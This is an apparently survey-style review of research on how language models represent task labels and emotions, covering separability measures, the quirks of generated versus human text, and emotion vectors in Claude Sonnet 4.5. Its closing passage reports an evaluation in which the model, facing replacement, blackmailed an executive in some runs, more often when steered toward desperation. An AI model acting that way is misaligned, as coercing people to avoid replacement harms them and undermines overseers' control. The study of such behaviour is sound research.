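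Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, found the same weakness on mostly human-written datasets, including TREC and SST-2 (film-review sentences labelled positive or negative). They proved that a model's accuracy on a two-class task can't exceed the best accuracy of a linear boundary on its activations, and that it reaches this limit when the readout lines up with that boundary. In Llama 2 70B, they switched off the 10% of attention heads that most strongly copy labels from earlier examples. Accuracy fell from 80.6% to 2.5%, although the activations for different classes remained largely separable. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left accuracy at 79.1%.

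These results support the claim about the readout but fit less well with the claim that demonstrations make the classes more separable. Yang and colleagues found only a small gap in separability between prompts with eight demonstrations and prompts with none, against an 80% gap in accuracy. Some of the disagreement may arise because they measured separability by the held-out accuracy of a trained classifier, which has little room to rise once it is high, while capacity can keep rising. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026), the two measures diverged as a model solved logic problems step by step. The capacity for an intermediate result peaked just before the model wrote it down and then dropped, but probes could still decode the result long afterwards.

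### Demonstrations of one task and the labels of another

Kirsanov and colleagues needed three labels per sentence to test whether a prompt for one task changes the separability of the others. They prompted the model to classify emotion, topic or intent, and each time measured the capacity for all three sets of labels. The prompt matched the measured labels in three of the nine resulting combinations. They divided each capacity by its baseline value for the same sentences.

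In the averaged sentence activations, demonstrations of any task raised capacity for all three sets of labels. For example, demonstrations of topic classification made emotions easier to separate, though less so than demonstrations of emotion classification. The instruction had a much weaker effect.

At the last token, adding demonstrations of one task still raised capacity for the other labels in earlier layers, but lowered it in later ones. Capacity for the demonstrated task stayed high up to the final layer. Kirsanov and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the model drops unneeded features as it computes its answer. The participation ratio fell for matching and non-matching labels alike, so it can't account for the difference. The correlations between the clouds' centres and their directions of spread did track the changes in capacity. Soft prompts reduced capacity for the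 unrelated labels even more than demonstrations did.

### The check on AG News and TREC

To check whether their findings depended on generated text, Kirsanov and colleagues repeated the single-task experiments on AG News and TREC. They dropped TREC's "Abbreviation" category because it had too few samples, which left five question types.

| Result on the generated corpus | Labels needed per sentence | Shown on AG News and TREC |
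|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with instructions and demonstrations | One | Yes, for both models |
| Capacity at each layer | One | Yes, for Llama 3.1 8B |
| Similar capacity in the best and worst runs | One | No |
| Effects of soft prompts | One | No |
| Effects of one task's demonstrations on other labels | At least two | No |

The appendix includes plots of capacity for the human-written sets but no discussion of how closely they match the main results. Only the shapes of the curves can be compared, because the capacity expected from structureless activations differs between datasets. The AG News sample has four classes of 63 points each, so by the calculation above this baseline is about 0.03, compared with 0.02 for the generated corpus.

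The labels are also easier to identify. A question that starts with "Where" usually asks for a location, and individual words often give away the topic of a news item, as they do in the generated sentences. Neither set includes text that conveys an emotion through the situation without naming it, which would be a harder test of how a prompt changes a representation. Yang and colleagues' SST-2 results come closer, but they cover only positive and negative sentiment.

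The cross-task result needed the most experimental control, and there is no corresponding result on human text. DailyDialog could partially test it using only topic and intention, since emotion labels are the scarcest. The topic labels would be noisy because they apply to whole dialogues, and many utterances, such as "Yes, of course", have no topic of their own.

### Later work

The paper appeared in the *Findings of NAACL 2025* in April 2025. Kirsanov and colleagues had promised to put the source code and all the figures on GitHub when it was published, but there seems to be no public repository. Other researchers therefore can't easily count how often each emotion occurs with each topic, or rerun the analysis on other sentences.

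*Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (Cheng and Kriegeskorte, 2026), the closest follow-up, also uses generated text. Its 1,920 short stories include 30 for every combination of eight emotions and eight topics, a joint balance that Kirsanov and colleagues did not report. Cheng and Kriegeskorte asked three language models either "What topic is this text about?" or "What emotion does this text express?" and recorded the last token's activation. They ran similar comparisons on two other text datasets and, with vision-language models, on three image datasets, one of them made up of 1,000 everyday photographs. In the results pooled across all these datasets, activations clustered more clearly by an attribute when the prompt asked about it, especially in later layers.

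This agrees with the late-layer result, and the photographs show that it isn't limited to generated material. But Cheng and Kriegeskorte compared one question with another, so the difference could come from a gain for the attribute asked about, a loss for the other attribute, or both. They also used no demonstrations, and demonstrations produced the most distinctive effects in the earlier study.

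In *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025) used human text to test whether a relevant instruction improves a sentence's representation. They placed instructions for four tasks, or lists of random words, before texts from datasets including AG News and IMDB film reviews, and trained probes on the activations. Relevant instructions did not consistently help, and random words sometimes did. They also measured how well the activations group by label. For AG News in BERT, the score was 94.87 without a prompt, 94.81 with random words and 94.78 with topic instructions. These results fit the finding that instructions hardly change a sentence's averaged activations, although the models tested (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) are much older and smaller than Llama 3.1 8B.

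Chun, Polo and Chung, whose team includes one of the original authors, measured capacity on longer outputs, which Kirsanov and colleagues had named as a gap. They again used constructed text: 256 nested true-or-false expressions and 256 applicant descriptions that a script assembled from templates.

### What comparing the same sentences cancels

Kirsanov and colleagues acknowledge that generated sentences "may not fully capture the complexity and variability of real-world language structure". The best defence of their results is that they used the same test sentences with every prompt. If Claude expressed emotions unusually plainly, and this raised capacity by half under every prompt, a baseline of 0.10 and a prompted value of 0.20 would become 0.15 and 0.30, so the prompt would still double capacity.

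This works only for quirks that affect all prompts equally. The demonstrations come from the same generator as the test sentences, so unlike an instruction, they can expose the model to that generator's patterns. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that, without countermeasures, their generator tended to use the name "Maya" in joyful stories and "Marcus" in angry ones. A demonstration about a joyful Maya would then help the model classify other stories about Maya. They prevented this by assigning names from a pool of 100. Kirsanov and colleagues report no such control, and a soft prompt trained on all 500 training sentences could learn even more of these patterns. Human corpora have such patterns too, so the AG News and TREC plots are a useful check, but only for their own labels.

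Wrong labels don't fully cancel out either. Capacity requires every sentence to be on its correct side, so a sentence that Claude wrote as angry but that reads as sad can keep $D^*$ high no matter how well a prompt separates the rest. Such errors would make the effect of prompts on emotion look smaller than it is. They would matter less for topic, where the labels are probably more reliable.

Prompt length also differs between conditions, regardless of which sentences are used. Forty demonstrations put roughly a thousand tokens before the test sentence. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, Ovcharov (2026) measured how far demonstrations moved the last token's activation when models sorted Ukrainian news by topic, then replaced the demonstrations with random text of the same length. The random text produced 79% of the original shift in Llama 3.3 70B but only 14% in IBM's Granite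 8B. A shift in activations does not necessarily make classes more separable, but capacity is measured using boundaries through the origin, so even shifting every sentence's activation identically can change it. Some of the rise that Kirsanov and colleagues attribute to seeing example sentences could therefore be an effect of length, and they had no random-text condition to rule this out.

For the cross-task result, any remaining link between the labels would matter most. Such a link, or prompt length, could produce part of the rise in capacity for unrelated labels in the middle layers, but neither explains the fall in the late layers well. Capacity for linked labels should rise together, and demonstrations of the matching task kept capacity high in the late layers despite being just as long.

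## How generated sentences differ from human writing

Comparing the same sentences under different prompts cancels only the quirks of generated text that affect every prompt equally. Knowing what the quirks are helps in judging the effects that remain. Measuring them requires pairs of human and generated texts with the same subject and genre, since otherwise a difference in subject could be mistaken for a difference in style.

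### Grammar and vocabulary

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) paired human and generated passages in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, starting with 12,000 English texts that ranged from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each text, gave the first to six language models, and asked for 500 more words in the same style. They then compared each continuation with the second human passage. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts had a continuation from every model.

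The comparison used 66 grammatical and rhetorical features from the work of the linguist Douglas Biber. These are some of the rates for OpenAI's GPT-4o:

| Feature | Invented example | Rate relative to human text |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "*Gripping the rail*, she waited" | 5.3 |
| "That" clause as subject | "*That he lied* was obvious" | 2.6 |
| Nominalisation | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 |
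| Phrasal coordination | "fear and anger" | 1.9 |
| Passive without an agent | "The vote was delayed" | about 0.5 |

Vocabulary differed even more. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human authors did and "tapestry" 155 times as often, with "tapestry" appearing in 23% of its outputs. Models trained to follow instructions used certain obscenities less than 1% as often as people did. This matters for emotion research because swearing is one of the most common ways to express anger.

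Most of these differences seem to come from instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to carry out requests. The versions of Llama 3 without this training used most features at close to human rates. But researchers who need sentences with specific content, such as an angry sentence about politics, nearly always use an instruction-tuned model, so they also get its style.

The style is easy to detect in 500 words. A classifier using only the 66 features distinguished human text from any one model's text, typically with 93 to 98% accuracy. It did much worse on a different genre, scientific abstracts written by the older GPT-3.5, so the signs of generated text vary.

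Other studies also found differences, but not always in the same direction. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with language models had 50% fewer pronouns than human essays, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2024) found that models used more pronouns, while human journalists used more nouns and adjectives. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) found systematic differences between *New York Times* articles and imitations by six models. A list of typical features from one study therefore may not describe another corpus.

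Human texts also differ from each other, so a raw difference between model and human text is hard to interpret. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore divides the average difference by the ordinary variation between two consecutive passages of human text.

### Three measures of repetition

The average style of a corpus doesn't determine how repetitive it is, so repetition has to be measured separately. Three measures are common.

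The first is the share of distinct n-grams. An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, and the measure is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number. The second is the compression ratio. A program such as gzip replaces repeated stretches of text with short pointers to their first occurrence, so repetitive text shrinks more:

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\text{original size}}{\text{compressed size}}$$

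A higher ratio means less variety, but some papers reverse the scale. In *SPA* (2026), for example, lower values mean more redundancy. Readers need to check the direction before comparing figures across papers.

Both measures can miss sentences that share a structure but no words. Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, therefore replaced every word with its part of speech. They define a syntactic template as a sequence of parts of speech that occurs at least a chosen number of times in a corpus. The third measure, the template rate, is the share of texts that contain at least one template.

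Consider three invented sentences:

- The weary nurse leaned against a silent monitor.
- Every nervous senator whispered about that final vote.
- Some furious coach shouted across this muddy pitch.

No word occurs twice, but all three have the structure determiner, adjective, noun, verb, preposition, determiner, adjective, noun.

| Share of distinct items | Words | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|
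| Single items | 24/24 = 1.00 | 5/24 = 0.21 |
| Pairs | 21/21 = 1.00 | 5/21 = 0.24 |
| Runs of six | 9/9 = 1.00 | 3/9 = 0.33 |

This corpus is as varied in vocabulary as it could be, but its structure is as repetitive as three sentences of this form allow, because all three possible runs of six occur in every sentence. If a template is any run of six that occurs three times, the template rate is 100%. Adding "Who ate my lunch this time?" lowers the rate to 75%.

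Length affects all these measures. A longer text is more likely to contain a template, so Shaib and colleagues also report templates per word, and *SPA* cuts every text to exactly 100 words before comparing them.

Lexical diversity within a single text can differ from diversity across a whole corpus. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* (2026) scored diversity within single texts, using roughly the number of words a text runs before its vocabulary starts to repeat. In one group of texts, language models averaged 191 and people averaged 97. But *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found a smaller vocabulary of words and phrases across whole generated corpora, with "one of the most" occurring 2,787 times, compared with 870 in the human corpus. A model can use a rich vocabulary in each text and still reuse the same words and phrases across texts. For a set of a thousand sentences, variety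 across texts is the relevant measure.

### Sentence structures that recur

Shaib and colleagues had several models summarise film reviews, news articles and medical studies, and compared the results with human-written summaries. They counted templates six words long.

| | Human summaries with a template | Model summaries with a template, on average | Templates per word, human | Templates per word, GPT-4o |
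|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 46% | 95% | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| News | 36% | 90% | 0.013 | 0.026 |
| Medical studies | 83% | 88% | 0.049 | 0.011 |

The first two columns suggest a large gap for films and news, but GPT-4o's higher rate for films is mostly an effect of length. The last two columns show that its film summaries had almost the same number of templates per word as the human ones, while its news summaries had twice as many. In medicine, where people write to a fixed format, most of the models had fewer templates per word than the human authors. Generated text is often more repetitive than human text, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the human text used for comparison.

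Shaib and colleagues looked for the source of the templates in the training data of OLMo, which is public. About 75% of the model's templates were among the common sequences in a sample of that data, compared with 34% of other sequences. Even so, instruction tuning could create the style, as the earlier finding suggests, if it makes a model more often use structures it had already learned.

### Whether other generators help

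Researchers can use several generators to reduce the influence of any one model's habits. *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* used seven. This helps less if all models write much the same thing, as Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind*. They had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times, then measured the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning). In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

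The dispute is over what to compare these numbers with. Randomly paired answers to different requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but they don't share a subject. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked at pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains, but much less than the original comparison implies.

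Neither team measured how varied human answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid participants but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. A river is a very old metaphor for time, so people might choose it as often as language models do.

Different models can express similar ideas in different styles. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) found that reviews by six models formed distinct clusters, one for each model. Using several generators therefore probably adds more variety in wording than in situations. It also creates a new risk that if one model writes most of the angry sentences, a probe could use that model's style to identify anger.

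### Varied prompts, existing stories and higher temperature

*Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator* (Yu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) tested varied prompts by asking GPT-3.5 for news articles on given topics. With a simple request, 68% of the articles were set in North America and 0.69% in Africa. A second set of prompts also specified a subtopic, a length, a style and a location, drawn at random for each article. Classifiers trained on the articles from the second set did better on real articles. Those generated articles also had a larger vocabulary than the first set, though still far smaller than that of the human articles. The 18 special requirements in Kirsanov and colleagues' prompts work on the same principle.

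Some of these attributes are safer for probing than others. Yu and colleagues drew location from the same list for every topic, so location could not predict the topic. Each topic had its own subtopics, which is harmless when training a news classifier. But in an emotion corpus, giving each emotion its own list of situations would confound emotion with situation.

More recent work shows that rewording a prompt can change the form of the answers more than their content. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of the metaphor request on 15 models. The most effective one, which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, raised the effective number of directions of variation in one model's answers from 17.4 to 28.9. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant, although the most common idea became less dominant.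 Counting situations or ideas separately therefore helps when checking whether a diversity constraint has worked.

Another remedy is to take the situations from existing stories. *Emo Pillars* (Shvets, 2025) gave Mistral-7B the plots of 2,000 films, books and television programmes and had it write things that each character might say while feeling various emotions. The resulting 300,000 utterances cover 28 categories. The average similarity among 10,000 random utterances was only 0.12, although two neutral utterances by the same character averaged 0.30. In an earlier project, GPT models extended human comments to make their emotion clearer, and they reused the same three words in 20 to 30% of cases within an emotion. The main results of *Emo Pillars* don't include a matching set written without plots, so they don't show how much of the variety came from the plots.

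Despite their greater variety, the utterances still differed from human text. A classifier trained on them reached an F1 score of 0.81 on held-out utterances from the same set, but only 0.28 on GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments with the same 28 categories. Earlier classifiers trained on GoEmotions itself scored only about 0.46 to 0.52, so noisy labels and the difficulty of the task explain part of the drop, but far from all of it.

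Shvets also had Mistral tone down the emotional wording of a third of the utterances. In one example, it removed the word "scared" from a frightened character's line, leaving "I'm not sure what to do. I need to land this plane." The classifier's score on these examples fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A new classifier trained on toned-down utterances reached only 0.69, so the explicit wording had carried much of the information about the label.

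*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that when models polished or rephrased human texts, they preserved the meaning but narrowed the range of styles.

The easiest way to get more varied wording is to raise the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. If one word is $r$ times as likely as another at temperature 1, it is $r^{1/T}$ times as likely at temperature $T$. A word that was 50 times as likely as another is only about 7 times as likely at temperature 2. Fresh wording becomes more likely, but so do words that don't fit the requested emotion. *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy* (2023) found that higher temperatures made generated texts more varied but often less faithful to their labels.

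Raising the temperature also does little to vary sentence structure. Shaib and colleagues varied OLMo's temperature from 0.8 to 0.95, along with other sampling settings, and 96 to 98% of the film summaries contained a template in every setting. Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 2.0 while excluding very unlikely words, and 61% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

### Why subjective labels suffer more

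The effect of generated text also depends on the label. In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write 3,000 texts per label for ten classification tasks. They trained classifiers on either human or generated texts and tested them all on human texts. One version of the generation prompts included no human examples, and the other included a few for each text. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the classes for the BERT-based classifiers.

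| Task | Trained on human text | Generated, no examples | Generated, with human examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Emotion in Reddit comments | 93.7 | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Emotion in tweets | 77.7 | 58.1 | 64.6 |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Sarcasm in news | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

Li and colleagues asked 54 crowd workers which tasks were more subjective, and training on generated text generally led to larger losses on the tasks they ranked as more subjective. Within a single task, classifiers trained on generated text also did better on texts whose labels people agreed on. Li and colleagues suggest that subjective categories take many forms, and that training data has to reflect this variety. A sports report nearly always mentions a team or a match, but sarcasm has no such standard vocabulary, and a generator may keep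 producing the most typical kind of sarcasm.

That is plausible, but another explanation also fits the table. Humour is supposed to be highly subjective, but the classifier trained on human text scored 97%. Perhaps the jokes in that corpus have a recognisable format that the other texts lack. The classifier could learn this format from human texts, and the generator could copy it after seeing some examples, which would explain the jump from 56.0 to 86.9. On this reading, part of the loss comes from missing the format, which is a quirk of the human corpus.

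Either way, the results matter for the corpus of Kirsanov and colleagues. Generated text handles topic labels like those in the corpus well, but it does badly with emotions and with two of the corpus's "intents", sarcastic and humorous. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models may do better, but the later *Emo Pillars* results show that emotion labels were still a problem in 2025, at least with a small generator.

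### The earlier dispute over templates

Before researchers generated test sentences with language models, they often filled in templates by hand, and the same argument arose about templates. In *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) tested 16 models on certain facts by having them fill a gap in a sentence. One version put every name into the same template, such as the name followed by "born" and a gap. The other used a natural sentence about the same fact, usually from Wikipedia.

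The models did better on natural sentences than on templates. On two datasets with both versions of each fact, average accuracy fell from 9.4% to 2.5% and from 21% to 11% when templates replaced the natural sentences. The largest reported drop was 42 percentage points, for BERT-large, from 72% to 30%, but the results table lists 56% for the natural version, which would make the drop 26 points. Some models' rankings also changed. RoBERTa-base ranked 12th of 16 on one natural dataset and 7th on its templates, although BERT-large ranked first on both. Models also tended to give the same answer for many different names when tested with templates.

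Shaier and colleagues conclude that natural text is the better way to measure how much a model knows. But natural sentences often contain extra clues. For example, a sentence may mention that someone is an American politician, which narrows down the likely birthplaces and dates. Some of natural text's advantage could come from these clues rather than from its wording.

The study also tested the models' answers rather than their activations. The work on demonstrations and readout showed that a model can answer badly while its activations still separate the classes, so a 26-point or even 42-point drop in answer scores does not imply a similar drop for a probe. The models were also small, with at most 355 million parameters, and far older than those researchers now probe. The warning that a fixed frame can change which model looks best still applies.

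### Effects on a probe

Suppose every generated sentence has the same polished style, and that this style adds a vector $s$ to the activation. In the simple additive picture used earlier for topics, the style cancels from a difference of means:

$$(e_{\text{angry}} + s) - (e_{\text{joyful}} + s) = e_{\text{angry}} - e_{\text{joyful}}$$

The direction is right, but human sentences lack $s$. If $s$ lies partly along the anger direction, all their scores shift by the same amount. This changes neither their order nor AUROC, but a cut-off chosen on generated sentences would flag too many or too few human sentences as angry.

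The larger problem with a shared style is that it narrows the range of language tested. If none of the generated sentences contains swearing, the probe can't use swearing as a shortcut, but the results also don't show how well it detects anger that people express by swearing. The additive picture may fail there as well, since a model could represent a sworn insult and a polite complaint quite differently.

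A feature that differs between the classes does not cancel out. If participial clauses are more common in the angry sentences than in the joyful ones, the anger direction partly represents participial clauses, just as it partly represented politics when most of the angry sentences were about politics.

The worst case is a dataset with generated sentences in one class and human sentences in the other, because all their differences in grammar, vocabulary and structure then separate the classes. The two kinds of sentences may also differ in emotion. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more anger-related words in language models' versions of scientific texts than in the originals, although a second corpus of paraphrases did not fully confirm the pattern.

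Researchers can check for such confounds before training a probe by counting templates and grammatical features in each class. They can also train a simple classifier on the parts of speech alone. If it predicts the emotion well above chance, sentence structure correlates with the label, and a successful probe may be detecting that structure.

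## Emotion vectors from 205,200 generated stories

In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study of how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions. They used a jointly balanced design that crosses 171 emotions with 100 topics. Unusually, the model they probed also wrote the stories, and they recorded its activations as it read them. They wanted to find directions that correspond to emotion concepts and to test whether these directions affect what Claude does as an assistant. They do not conclude that the model feels anything.

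### What Claude wrote

The emotions run alphabetically from "afraid" to "worthless". The topics are one-line premises, such as "A neighbor wants to install a fence" or "A tenant receives an eviction notice". For every pair of emotion and topic, Claude wrote 12 one-paragraph stories about a character who feels that emotion. This makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total.

Under the prompt printed in the appendix, Claude must write several stories at once, each with a fresh start, in a mix of first and third person and without repeated phrases. It must never use the emotion word "or any direct synonyms of it", and has to convey the emotion through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and the situation.

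The appendix also includes five randomly selected stories for each of 12 emotions. None of these 60 stories contains the word for its emotion, but the ban on synonyms worked less well. A happy character has a "delighted" laugh and a calm character has a "relaxed" posture, and both words are on the list of 171 emotions.

Some stock gestures recur too. Four characters wipe their hands on their jeans, two of them nervous, one desperate and one guilty. Eight stories include a character named Marcus, but they cover seven different emotions, so at least in this small sample the name is a poor predictor of the label.

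### From stories to vectors

For each story, Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens from the 50th onwards, mostly using a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They skipped the first 49 tokens because an activation depends only on the text so far, and the emotion may not be clear by then. One sad story opens with a coach watching a player through glass doors, which could lead to almost any emotion.

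Tokens that carry no emotion add about the same amount to every emotion's average, so they would cancel out later, but they would also dilute the signal. If they made up a third of the tokens, the final vector would be a third shorter. The sample stories are roughly 100 words long, so starting at the 50th token leaves out about the first third of each story.

Let $m_e$ be the average over the 1,200 stories for emotion $e$. The emotion vector is a difference of means, in the variant that subtracts the mean of the whole dataset:

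$$u_e = m_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} m_{e'}$$

Every average $m_e$ covers the same 100 topics in equal shares. The eviction stories probably all mention landlords and rent, whatever the emotion. That shared content shifts all 171 averages by the same amount, so the subtraction removes it. If Claude had chosen its own topics, it might have written more eviction stories for "desperate" than for other emotions, and the desperate vector would then partly represent eviction.

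However, crossing topics with emotions balances only the premises of the stories, and the events still vary. Two of the sample stories seem to share the premise that someone has cut down a tree the character once planted. In the happy version, the tree was cut down to make room for a children's hospital, and the brother who was ill when the character planted it has recovered. In the guilty version, the character planted the tree with a friend who later died, and then stopped visiting it. Claude has to invent circumstances that justify each emotion, so the happy vector may partly represent recoveries and good news. This may be acceptable in a study of concepts, since good news is part of what people associate with happiness.

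### Projecting out neutral variation

Sofroniew and colleagues found that features unrelated to emotion could affect how strongly the model's activations aligned with these vectors. To reduce this effect, they generated emotionally neutral dialogues between a person and an AI assistant on the same topics. The prompt ruled out even polite phrases such as "Great question!".

They then applied principal component analysis to the activations on the neutral dialogues. This method finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They took enough of these components to explain 50% of the variance and removed them from every emotion vector. van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, who repeated the analysis on two small open models, write the step as

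$$v_e = u_e - \sum_{k=1}^{K} (u_e \cdot p_k)\, p_k$$

where $p_1, \dots, p_K$ are the neutral components, each of length 1.

Suppose activations have only two dimensions, the raw anger vector is $u = (3, -1)$, and the neutral dialogues vary mainly along $p = (0.6, 0.8)$, perhaps because some contain computer code and others don't. The calculation is:

$$u \cdot p = 3 \times 0.6 - 1 \times 0.8 = 1$$

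$$v = (3, -1) - 1 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, -1.8)$$

Suppose that adding code to a text shifts its activation by $(3, 4)$, which is five steps along $p$. With the raw vector, the text's anger score rises by $3 \times 3 - 1 \times 4 = 5$, even though the code adds no anger. With the cleaned vector, the score changes by $2.4 \times 3 - 1.8 \times 4 = 0$.

The projection also removes any part of the emotion that lies along $p$. In this example, it removes a tenth of the vector's squared length. The loss was 18% in Hollowell (2026), *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, a close replication that ran Google's Gemma 2 27B on 205,200 new stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5.

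More importantly, the method can only remove what varies in the neutral dialogues. Assistants answering factual questions rarely describe sweaty palms or racing hearts, so the projection probably leaves these habits of Claude's fiction in the vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues write that the vectors are "likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds" and report that their qualitative findings hold without the projection, which mainly reduced token-to-token noise in the scores. The evidence for the vectors therefore comes from other checks.

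### Checks on stories and natural text

Sofroniew and colleagues first checked the stories by reading ten for each of 30 emotions. This can reveal whether Claude ignored the requested emotion, but they don't report what share of the stories passed. Hollowell also read ten stories for each of 30 emotions, from his own set, and judged that 298 of the 300 clearly showed the intended emotion. In one of the other two, a character meant to be perplexed came across as guilty.

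Hollowell did all the coding himself, so there is no measure of agreement between readers. It is also much easier to check a story against a known label than to pick the label from 171 options. The options include "afraid", "scared", "frightened" and "terrified", and few readers could tell which of these Claude had been asked for. A high pass rate is evidence that the stories convey the broad emotion, but not that they capture such fine distinctions.

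Sofroniew and colleagues also checked where in the stories the vectors were active. Activation was generally highest in passages that express the emotion or let a reader infer it. This makes it less likely that the vectors mainly represent a general property of a story's style, which would be present throughout.

Next, they ran Claude on large collections of other documents, including books, web text and real conversations with chatbots, and looked at the passages that scored highest on each vector. These passages illustrated the matching emotions, so the vectors don't respond only to short stories by Claude.

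A probe can fail this check after doing well on generated text. In a separate experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions a character in a generated dialogue was feeling, even if the character hid it or talked about something else. On held-out dialogues, its accuracy was between 39% and 83% depending on the type of scenario, while guessing would score about 7%. But its scores on natural documents were very low overall, and even the highest-scoring passages contained little discernible emotion. The researchers suspected that it had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. The held-out dialogues couldn't have revealed such a problem because they came from the same generator.

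Hollowell's closer look at natural text suggests some caution even about the vectors that pass. Their top passages were generally emotional, but for 90 of the 171 vectors (53%), the strongest token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, whitespace or a function word such as "the". Random directions peaked on such tokens 66% of the time. Eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same token, a digit in a placeholder for someone's name. The vectors can be used to find emotional passages, but the strongest token in a passage is a poor guide to what they respond to, and similar emotions are hard to tell apart by their strongest examples.

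### Implied emotions and changed numbers

To test whether the vectors depend on emotion words, Sofroniew and colleagues used 12 short user messages that imply an emotion without naming it. In one, the user's daughter has just taken her first steps, and in another, someone who has been unemployed for 18 months has received an eviction notice. They measured the activation just before Claude's reply, and the vector for the intended emotion generally responded strongly.

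The "loving" vector was active for all 12 messages, probably because Claude was preparing a caring reply. At this position, the vectors reflect the emotional tone of the coming answer as well as the user's situation. Some of the messages also hint strongly at the emotion, such as the one for guilt, which ends with "I feel terrible". The test rules out that the vectors simply detect the 171 emotion words, but they could still be detecting other suggestive wording.

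The researchers controlled for wording by changing only a number. In one template, a user reports taking a dose of the painkiller Tylenol for back pain, ranging from safe to dangerous. In a similar message, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg. The "terrified" vector responded more strongly to 8,000 mg, but only in later layers, which can combine the number with the rest of the message.

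The two messages are nearly identical in style, length and vocabulary, so these can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence that the vectors respond to what a text means. It doesn't show that they respond only to meaning, because a vector that represents both fear and sweaty palms would also score the overdose message higher.

### Dialogues, human ratings and steering

The vectors could also have depended on the format, since all the stories are narratives about a character. To test this, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with a separate, randomly chosen emotion for each speaker. They computed new vectors from the activations on each speaker's own turns. On the messages with implied emotions, scores from the story vectors accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in scores from the dialogue vectors (mean $r^2$ of 0.66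 across emotions). This suggests that the story format isn't the main source of the vectors, but they could still reflect habits that Claude has in both formats.

Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense or activated they are). Sofroniew and colleagues computed the principal components of the 171 emotion vectors and compared them with published human ratings for 45 of the emotions. The first component correlated with valence at 0.81, and the second with arousal at 0.66.

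This shows that the vectors are not arbitrary, but it is weaker evidence about the model than the figures suggest. The researchers expected a much simpler representation of the stories' words to show a similar structure, and Hollowell tested this on Gemma. He averaged the tokens' input embeddings, which are their vectors before any layer has processed them, so the result depended only on which words the stories contained.

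| Correlation with human ratings in Gemma 2 27B | Word vectors only | Layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Claude's choice of words already contains much of the valence structure but little of the arousal structure, so arousal is better evidence that the model computes something about emotion. But Hollowell found the arousal result only in later layers and with the full list of emotions. When he repeated the analysis with random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43, so he does not count arousal as replicated.

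The last check was steering, which means adding a multiple of a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. When Claude completed "He feels", steering with an emotion vector made the matching emotion word more likely. Steering also changed Claude's behaviour. In one test, Claude played an AI system at a fictional company and found out that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to 0%.

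Steering shows that the emotion vectors influence what Claude does, but not that they represent only emotions. The desperate vector could make Claude act desperately even if it also encoded some of the plots of the desperate stories.

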